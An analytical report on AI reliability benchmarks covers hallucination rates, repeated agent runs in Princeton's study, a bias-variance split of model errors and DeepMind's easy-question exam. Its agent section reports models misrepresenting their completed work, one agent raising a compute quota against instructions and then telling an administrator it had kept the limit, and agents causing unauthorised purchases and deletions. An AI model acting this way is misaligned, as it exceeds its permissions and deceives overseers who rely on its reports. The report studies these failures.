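### Independent results on AA-Omniscience

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, which asks models factual questions in 42 economically important fields. Its hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those where the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) collected these rates in June 2026.

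| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28% |

The blog concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2, but this is true only as a share of the questions each model gets wrong or declines. If GPT-5.5 had answered 60% of all questions correctly and GLM-5.2 30%, GPT-5.5 would have given wrong answers to 34% of all questions and GLM-5.2 to 20%, a ratio of 1.7.

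A single update can change both a model's knowledge and its tendency to guess. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after a week. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that accuracy rose by eight points and the hallucination rate fell from 60% to 54%. For a model that started at 40% accuracy, those changes would reduce wrong answers from 36% of all questions to 28%.

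In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test, removing questions that were public or had become too easy and correcting faulty ones. Models scored about two points lower on average on its combined index, which Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy alone.

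Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the revised test, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*). By the benchmark's usual definition, this means it answered at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly, and at most about 5% of those it attempted. The 4.2% is one model's score, though Voss calls it an error floor, and the lowest rate in the June table was 28%. The result suggests that a model can answer many questions correctly and still decline almost every question it would get wrong. The score doesn't measure how many questions Gemini 4 Carbon declined but would have answered correctly.

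The total number of errors may not fall even if models make fewer errors per question. Voss also cites a tracker that by June 2026 had identified 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. More lawyers may be using the tools, and courts may be better at spotting invented cases.

### Model size, reasoning effort and generation

Larger models recall more facts, but they don't reliably guess less often when they lack an answer. Among the three GPT-5 reasoning models, SimpleQA accuracy falls from 55% to 22% to 11% as the models get smaller, and the share of attempted answers that are wrong rises from 42% to 54% to 74%. The full model still gives more wrong answers overall than either smaller version because it rarely abstains. In the June results for AA-Omniscience, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, guessed more than three times as often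 when it lacked the answer as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion. The two models come from different developers, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that training can easily outweigh that effect.

The evidence on reasoning is similarly mixed. Without search, the non-reasoning model GPT-4o got 5.6% of its FActScore claims wrong, while the reasoning model o3 got 24.2% wrong. In the next generation, the reasoning model made fewer errors, with 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking and 6.9% for gpt-5-main. Strong reasoning also doesn't make up for missing knowledge. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, each solved 78% of the reasoning questions but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively.

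Changing the effort setting on one model would be a cleaner test than comparing two models. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol in factual accuracy was especially large at very low reasoning settings. The newer model therefore seems to depend less on long reasoning to avoid errors. Headline results can hide such differences because the scores in OpenAI's announcement are the maximum at any effort, according to a disclaimer quoted by Fortune.

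Newer generations have usually been more accurate, but the share of questions they answer wrongly instead of abstaining, among those they don't answer correctly, has not fallen steadily. Between o1 and o3, accuracy rose on both tests, but that share also rose, from 30% to 80% on PersonQA and from 83% to 100% on SimpleQA. GPT-5.1 Thinking made more errors than GPT-5 Thinking, and Mythos 5.1 made more than Mythos 5. A fixed minimum error rate would not produce changes in both directions between closely related models. The changes fit better with developers setting a different balance between answering and abstaining each time, intentionally or not.

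### Hallucinations inside agent runs

Agents also make false statements about their own work. OpenAI measured this on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, counting final reports that misrepresented completed actions, tool access, checks or work still in progress. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol produced such reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a search engine, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message omitted that the tool was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI ran both tests without the standing instructions that discourage such behaviour in its products, so rates should be lower in ordinary use.

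Anthropic's models have improved too. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 4.6% of Fable 5's.

In the same month, Fable 5 guessed on 48% of the AA-Omniscience questions it did not answer correctly, so a model can guess often about obscure facts while reporting its own work honestly. A model asked about an obscure fact may have nothing to consult, but an agent's context usually contains a record of what it did. An agent can still give a false report when it has that record. In a 2025 Apollo Research test described in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini card, an agent raised a computing quota from 100 credits to 500 against instructions, then told an administrator that it had kept to the original limit.

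Honest reporting doesn't ensure that a model completes its task either. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at reporting that a search tool was missing, but in nearly all its failed ThinkingBox runs it did not recover after a tool returned an error, a refusal or an empty result.

Instructions can also change an agent's errors without changing what the model knows. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplace software with ambiguous requests and similar-looking records, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases or deleted data. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such an outcome in 18.8% of cases. When OpenAI added a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate fell to 8.0%, and destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero. GPT-6 Astra's rates were 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it. Many of these failed steps are not hallucinations, and a test of factual recall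 would not predict them.

Recall matters most when an agent relies on its memory for a fact it could have looked up. Suppose a task depends on five facts as difficult as the questions put to Model A and Model B. From memory alone, Model A gets all five right 8% of the time and Model B almost never does. If every abstention instead leads to a successful search, Model A succeeds 17% of the time and Model B 33%. Model B becomes the better agent despite its weaker recall because it searches for facts it can't recall. If the scaffold makes the agent look up every fact, neither model's recall matters, and the remaining errors come from searching and reading.

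## The same agent tasks run again and again: accuracy, consistency and model size

A hallucination rate measures how often a model was wrong, but not whether it would be wrong about the same things if asked again. Two studies tested this by giving models the same tasks many times. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, both released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divided models' errors into a systematic part, which repeats across attempts, and a random part, which doesn't.

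### How the Princeton team tested agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The other set is the airline part of τ-bench, a customer-service test by Yao and colleagues. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

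Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The team set the temperature to zero where possible. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Runs can still differ at zero, because rounding varies with how many other requests the server is handling. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at their default settings.

The team then changed the conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Other software renamed data fields, changed date formats and made some tool calls fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. Finally, GPT-4o checked the records of the runs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a cancellation that the customer hadn't requested.

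This produced twelve measures, which the researchers sorted into four dimensions that they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives new wording, new formats and faults | Accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
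| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity) |

On a single task, an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for outcome consistency. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

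The consistency dimension also covers the steps an agent takes. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file and calculates in one run, then opens the file, searches and calculates in the next. It scores 1 for its mix of actions, which is identical in both runs, but only 0.33 for their order, because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of a possible three. Another measure compares the cost, time and number of calls from run to run.

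Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a good average.

### What improved and what barely did

The next table compares three of the models, using Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA and the τ-bench pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. The GAIA figures for the two older models are inferred from their averages over both benchmarks. GPT-5.2 ran in its non-reasoning setting.

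| Test | Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench | Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench | Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench | Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench | Tasks with no broken rule | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| GAIA | Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
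| GAIA | Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA | Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GAIA | Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Rule-breaking fell most clearly, with Claude 3 Haiku breaking at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The most common violation across all the models was a wrong charge or refund. Most violations were minor, but a rare serious one could still rule out unattended use.

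Outcome consistency hardly rose on τ-bench, and on GAIA the weakest model's outcomes were more consistent than GPT-5.5's. Agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they took. Across the 15 models, GAIA consistency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistency in resource use, meaning that its cost, time and number of calls typically varied by about half their average between runs of the same question.

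Most models handled faults and changed formats well, but rewording the instructions had a larger effect. On GAIA, the score for reworded instructions ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, so the most sensitive model lost about a third of its accuracy. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may follow a different line of research, whereas a misreading does less damage on τ-bench because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid.

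The scores for handling faults were high partly because the test was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then automatically retried the call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls returned an error that the agent had to handle.

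Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 scored higher overall than the non-reasoning GPT-5.2 (0.79 against 0.72), but nearly all of that gain came from robustness, because GPT-5.2 had lost 38% of its accuracy when tools failed. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows a higher overall score on τ-bench, 0.89.

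### Confidence that is right on average

Calibration and discrimination are two separate parts of predictability. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped tasks by the agent's stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracted the average gap from 1. GPT-5.5's score of 0.88 on GAIA means its confidence was off by 12 percentage points on average. Claude 3 Haiku's was off by 62 points. It solved 13% of the tasks, so if it was overconfident in every group, its average stated confidence was about 75%.

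Discrimination is the chance that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it solved than about a randomly chosen task it failed. Confidence ratings unrelated to the outcome would score 0.5. GPT-5.5's discrimination on GAIA was barely higher than Claude 3 Haiku's and slightly lower than GPT-5.2's. The most accurate model on GAIA, which solved 79.2% of the tasks, had the lowest discrimination, at 0.57.

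Rising accuracy can improve a model's calibration score even if the model gets no better at judging when it is right. A model that claimed 85% confidence on every task would score 0.28 for calibration if it solved 13% of tasks and 0.94 if it solved 79%. Higher accuracy can't explain all of the progress in calibration, since GPT-5.2 solved only a third of the GAIA tasks and still scored 0.81. But the 85% example shows why a good calibration score is little help in predicting which tasks will fail.

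An agent needs discrimination to stop and ask for help at the right moments. On τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues checked whether accuracy would rise if agents declined the tasks they were least sure about. For most models this was no better than declining tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. The team used the confidence agents stated after finishing, because ordinary users of commercial models can't see the models' internal probabilities. Confidence stated after a task also comes too late to prevent a mistake such as a wrong refund.

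### Why weak models can look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. The finding also depends partly on the formula used to measure consistency.

Outcome consistency gives repeated failure the same score as repeated success. A task that an agent solves in nine of ten runs scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and a task it solves in one of ten runs also scores (2 × 0.1 − 1)² = 0.64. Pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, distinguishes the two tasks. For k = 5, it is 59% for the first and 0.001% for the second.

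A weak model therefore has an advantage in outcome consistency. If a model's accuracy is a, its consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)², the score it would get if every task had the same chance of success. Claude 3 Haiku, with 12.9% accuracy on GAIA, could not have scored below 0.55 however erratic it was, while GPT-5.5 could have scored as low as 0.07.

Dividing each model's inconsistency (1 minus its consistency score) by the maximum possible at its accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The table shows this ratio for six of the 15 models, using Princeton's published GAIA results.

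| GAIA accuracy | Outcome consistency | Lowest possible score | Inconsistency as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% (Claude 3 Haiku) | 0.84 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.24 | 24% |
| 33.2% (GPT-5.2) | 0.58 | 0.11 | 47% |
| 62.8% (GPT-5.5) | 0.60 | 0.07 | 43% |
| 68.5% | 0.84 | 0.14 | 19% |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 24% |

Claude 3 Haiku has the same score as the two strongest models in the table, but much of its consistency comes from failing nearly everything. After adjusting for accuracy, it is clearly more erratic than they are. Across all 15 models, the eight with accuracy above 45% average 26% of their maximum inconsistency, and the seven with accuracy below 35% average 37%. More capable models are therefore somewhat more consistent on GAIA, even after this adjustment.

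Part of the researchers' finding still holds after the adjustment. The model with 25.7% accuracy is as consistent as the one with 79.2%, and GPT-5.5 is less consistent than several weaker models. Accuracy is also only a rough guide to size, because a recent small model can easily outperform an old large one. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models, so the researchers grouped them into types such as "efficient" and "reasoning".

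An earlier version of the study gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%, according to AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers' own summary of it. That version's formula overestimated the spread of results by 25% for five runs, so any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software raised to zero. The scores were therefore in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. The June 2026 version replaced them with the smooth scale.

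That share is easier to interpret than the new score, and the score can be used to calculate a range for it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 on GAIA. If every task with mixed results had split four to one, GPT-5.5 would have got the same result in all five runs on 38% of tasks. If every one had split three to two, the figure would be 58%. GPT-5.5 therefore sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on between 42% and 62% of GAIA tasks.

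Higher consistency is not always better. If engineers removed every source of randomness, an agent would give the same result for the same request every time and score a perfect 1 for consistency, but it would be no more likely to succeed at any task. The researchers note that variety is useful in work such as brainstorming.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two equally accurate models can differ in whether they fail on the same tasks each time. If the failures are consistent, the model's owner can find those tasks and route them to a person, but not if the failures change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that is always right would also be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could safely claim full confidence. But they expect testers to keep devising harder tasks, and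 no current model is close to always being right on realistic ones.

The GAIA results support this reply. GPT-5.5 is fairly close in capability to the model with 68.5% accuracy, but has more than twice as much adjusted inconsistency.

Over both benchmarks together, however, reliability follows accuracy quite closely. The six most accurate models in Princeton's results are also the six most reliable. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but the difference is moderate, and the scale of the scores makes it look larger than it is. The weakest model has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability score of 0.69, which leaves limited room for improvement, while the top-ranked model has 74.6% accuracy and a score of 0.87. The top-ranked model fails 70% fewer tasks than the weakest and is 58% closer to perfect reliability.

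The study ran each benchmark with only one scaffold. The researchers acknowledge that others could produce quite different results, and they plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A scaffold that checked the records after every change, for example, might turn many mixed results into steady successes. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, a single task changes accuracy by nearly four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgments, which can be wrong.

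The scaffold can cause failures that look like model errors. While preparing the June version, the team found that its GAIA agent had failed every task involving an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. The team also found that agents could find the correct answers in a stored file or in copies on the web, and blocked access to both.

### Splitting error into a systematic and a random part

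Hägele and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, asked a related question about AI safety. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal is dangerous in a different way from one that acts erratically. To tell the two apart, they borrowed a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The term "error-incoherence" means variance divided by total error, or the random share of the error.

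Suppose an agent tries to repair the same piece of software ten times, and a test checks each attempt. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. If p is the share of passes, the total error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a systematic part, (1 − p)², and a random part, p(1 − p).

| Passes in ten runs | Total error | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
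| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single pass-or-fail test, the random share of an agent's error always equals its success rate. An agent that passes nine times out of ten has little error left, and most of it is random. A high random share therefore doesn't mean the model is bad.

The researchers applied this version to each of the tests that check repairs to the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They used a related formula based on probabilities for the multiple-choice tests GPQA (science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also asked models about their attitudes to matters such as being switched off. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025.

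They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they collected three answers to each of ten prompts, which contained different sample questions. Some of the "random" part therefore comes from changes in the prompt, as in Princeton's test with reworded instructions.

Models' answers to the same safety question could change a lot between attempts. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched on almost every attempt between two answers about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

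### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that the random share rose with the length of the model's reasoning, and on SWE-bench with the number of actions the agent took. This held for all the frontier models and types of task they measured. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check, they split the answers to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had a much higher random share, although its accuracy was about the same.

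This comparison holds the question fixed, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers, because a model may also reason for longer when an attempt has already gone wrong. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning a model was allowed, accuracy improved and the random share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Allowing a model to reason more is therefore different from a model happening to reason for longer than usual. The researchers suggest that a larger allowance leaves more room for backtracking and correction.

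The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models were more accurate in every group, and gained most on the hardest questions. The random share of the error fell with model size on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, because there the systematic part shrank faster than the random part. The researchers describe this trend as noisy. Gemma 3 models also showed it, but on MMLU Llama 3 models did not. Reasoning length predicted the random share better than model size did.

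Some of the rise with model size may come from how the random share is calculated. If a larger model answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time instead of 20%, the random share of its error on a pass-or-fail measure doubles from 20% to 40%, even though its total error falls by a quarter. Models succeed less often on harder tasks, which by itself would lower the random share. The share rose anyway, which makes the finding about difficulty more convincing.

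The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each model then took 2,048 steps, starting each one where its previous step ended. Larger models followed the correct path for longer. As the models grew, their systematic error shrank much faster than their random error. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over a long sequence. But these models always chose their most likely output, so "random" here means variation between starting points, not between repeated runs.

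None of these experiments shows why variance grows with length. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations accumulate over a sequence unless something corrects them. They did not test this explanation, which is close to the compounding argument.

### Averaging several runs

Averaging several answers should reduce any random part of a model's error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, each with a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. As expected from theory, the random part of the error fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the systematic part stayed the same.

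An agent that passes a test in five runs out of ten has a total error of 0.50, of which 0.25 is systematic and 0.25 is random. Averaging five runs cuts the random part to 0.05, so the total error falls to 0.30 and the random share falls from 50% to 17%. Averaging more runs can't bring the error below 0.25, because it doesn't reduce the systematic part.

That limit applies to averaging but not to voting. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time, averaging its answers gives that option a probability of about 0.6, while a vote among enough independent answers will almost always choose it.

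An agent often can't use either method on whole tasks because its actions change things. For example, it can't cancel the same booking 32 times and average the results. The researchers expect other kinds of error correction to reduce the random part of the error too, but they tested only averaging in detail.

### How far the "hot mess" conclusion reaches

Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of very capable AI systems on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Several features of the study limit how strongly it supports this prediction.

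A systematic error need not involve a goal. A model that has never seen a person's birthday, or an agent that lacks the software to open Excel files, will fail the same way each time. The measure separates repeated errors from scattered ones, and only repeated errors could come from a wrong goal.

The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training goals behind them were not badly specified. They warn that the systematic part of the error could dominate if developers train capable models towards the wrong objective, so they think their results make work on flawed training goals more important.

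Another piece of their evidence, a survey of 15 people, is weak because the sample is very small and the survey measures only impressions. Some participants ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by how coherently they behave. The entities that the first group considered more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second.

### Where the two studies agree

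Both studies measure the variation p(1 − p) in the results of repeated runs. Princeton's outcome consistency is 1 minus four times the average variation, while Hägele and colleagues divide the variation by the total error, so the two measures can rank the same models differently. Claude 3 Haiku and the most accurate model on GAIA both have an outcome consistency of 0.84. But the random share of their error, calculated from Princeton's figures, is about 5% for Claude 3 Haiku and 19% for the stronger model, because the stronger model's total error is much smaller.

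GPT-5.5 has the highest share of random error of the 15 models on GAIA, at 27%. Using only five runs per task understates this share by about a fifth, and setting the temperature to zero probably lowered it for some models. Even so, most of the error on GAIA was systematic for every model, so the agents mainly kept failing the same tasks. In the ThinkingBox tests, Li and colleagues also found mostly systematic error for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, but mostly random error for Kimi-K3.

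Across the studies, more capable models were not automatically more consistent. The findings on task difficulty differ somewhat. In the Princeton results, outcome consistency rose on harder GAIA questions for some models and fell for others, probably because a model that can't solve any hard questions fails them consistently. Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of errors increased more regularly as tasks got harder.

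Neither study shows a fixed minimum error rate. On both Princeton benchmarks, accuracy rose greatly in about two years, and the researchers did not test whether it was approaching a limit. In the Qwen3 experiments, total error kept falling as models grew, even where the random share of that error rose. When Hägele and colleagues say that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence, they are referring to the random share of the error, not the total.

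Neither random nor systematic errors necessarily come from a limit intrinsic to the model. When an agent fails a task only some of the time, the model is able to do it, so better checks or another attempt may remove the failures. Systematic failures can also be fixed without changing the model. The Princeton agent consistently failed on Excel files until the team repaired its scaffold.

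## Easy questions that must be answered correctly every time

The Princeton tasks were hard enough that many failures may have come from missing ability. Slips are easier to see on very easy questions. On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test of such questions, which Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humanity's First Exam*. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of expert-level questions.

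### The questions and the score

The exam has 544 prompts in 20 categories, such as simple arithmetic, everyday physics and following strict formatting instructions. Of these, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. One image shows coffee mugs, and the model must say how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign with letters in several colours, and the model must name the colour of each word's third letter. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue. Models from several developers get these questions wrong.

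The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The researchers ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, without standing instructions, web search or the ability to run code.

The main score, family pass^4, extends pass^k to a whole family of prompts. A model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four for each of the four prompts. Each prompt was attempted six times, so the score must have some way of handling which four attempts count. Kelly and colleagues build on the measure by Yao and colleagues, which averages over every possible choice. Under that method, a prompt with five right answers out of six earns 5/15, or a third, of the credit. The published results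 fit this method, since the best score, 92.4%, equals about 125.7 of the 136 families, which means some families must have earned partial credit.

### Nearly perfect once, much less so every time

The five leading models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and each solved every prompt family at least once. When every try had to succeed, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. All 18 models scored lower when every try had to succeed than when one success was enough, by between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points.

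OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on families, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. A model could score that low and still get most easy questions right. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time would score about 18.5% on families.

The evidence on model size is only indirect. Kelly and colleagues compared twelve models in detail, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including cheaper "fast-tier" models. All twelve solved at least 98.5% of families at least once, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%, so models that look almost identical when one success is enough can differ widely in reliability.

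A company's flagship isn't always its most reliable model either. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on families and ranked below the company's Gemini 4 Neon. Carbon also had the lowest hallucination rate among the more accurate models on AA-Omniscience, but declining to answer doesn't help on a test where every question needs a right answer. At OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Sol came close behind Astra, with 97.3% on single tries.

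Small differences in rank mean little. With only 136 families, chance in which questions were selected could move a score of 92.4% by up to about 4.5 points in either direction. Scores also shift with how much computation a model uses for each answer, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

### Are the errors scattered or concentrated?

If errors were independent, as LeCun assumes, a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all 16 right in 61% of families (0.97^16). The leading models averaged 85.8%. Even the lowest of the five scored 80.5%, above the 72% that independent errors would give a model with 98% accuracy.

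This comparison depends on how many right answers the score requires per family. If it required only four, independent errors would give a score of 0.97^4, or 89%, and the observed 85.8% would not suggest that errors were concentrated. Because it requires 16, the errors must be concentrated in certain questions. Getting all 16 answers in a family right was about as hard as getting five independent ones right.

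The table shows how different patterns of error would affect the family score of a model with 97% accuracy.

| Pattern of errors | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| Every answer has a 3% chance of being wrong | 61% |
| 6% of prompts fail half the time, each in a different family | 78% |
| 3% of prompts always fail, each in a different family | 88% |
| 6% of prompts fail half the time, grouped into whole families | 94% |
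| 3% of prompts always fail, grouped into whole families | 97% |

The observed average lies between the second and third rows, but a mixture of the patterns could also produce it. The family score alone can't distinguish prompts that a model always gets wrong from groups of related prompts that it sometimes gets wrong. The difference affects the remedy, because voting can't correct an answer that is wrong every time.

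The leading models solved every family at least once, but if one right answer to any of the four prompts counts as solving a family, a model could still fail one variant on every attempt.

Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster by family. Its 2.2% error rate on single tries is equivalent to getting about 12 of the 544 prompts wrong every time. If the model had missed at most one prompt per family, it would have lost at least 12 families' worth of credit. It lost only about ten, so it must have made errors on two or more variants in some families. Changing the wording or layout did not always prevent the error, which suggests that the model had trouble with the underlying skill.

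### Pictures and extra reasoning

In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) cites the technical report's finding that errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%.

This concentration is partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include an image. Even after allowing for that, models were at least twice as likely to answer a prompt wrongly if it included an image.

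Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A likely explanation is that step-by-step reasoning helps only if the model starts with the right information. DeepSeek-R1 could count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling out the word, because the prompt contained the whole word. A model that misses a mug in a picture will use the wrong number of mugs, however long it reasons.

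If that is right, the two kinds of error need different remedies. More reasoning or a short program can prevent many mistakes in counting letters or applying a rule. Visual errors probably require better training on images or a tool that supplies the information in another form. Of these remedies, the exam tests only extra reasoning, because the models had no tools.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

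The researchers chose these easy questions because models had trouble with them, so an error rate of 2% or 3% is less alarming than it sounds. They first collected widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed AI models making elementary mistakes. They built a pilot set of 500 prompts from these and other sources, used it to identify 23 basic skills, and then wrote new seed questions for each skill.

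A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. In all, 321 seeds met the criteria, and the final exam contains 136 families.

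An invented example shows how much such a filter can raise the error rate. Suppose that models err once in 1,000 tries on 90% of easy questions and once in five on the other 10%. Their average error rate is 2.1%. The chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 2% for a question of the first kind and 99% for one of the second. About 85% of the questions that pass the filter are therefore of the second kind, and the models' average error rate on the filtered set is 17%, eight times the rate on all the easy questions.

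The size of the effect is unknown. It should be weaker for models outside the panel, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, to the extent that their errors differ from the panel's, and for variants that cause fewer errors than their seed. The scores show how models do on easy questions that earlier models sometimes failed, so they are not estimates of how often models get everyday questions wrong.

The panel's makeup may also have affected the ranking. It included two models from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. Models from the same developer tend to share errors, so the filter may have selected more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. This may explain little of OpenAI's lead, though, because newer models could lack many of their predecessors' weaknesses.

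People didn't find all the questions trivial either. The researchers kept a seed only if at least three of four raters answered it correctly. According to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' accuracy. If this average covers the final seeds, one of the four raters was wrong on about 37% of them. A single attempt per person doesn't show how often someone would answer all 16 prompts in a family correctly, so the models' family scores have no human equivalent.

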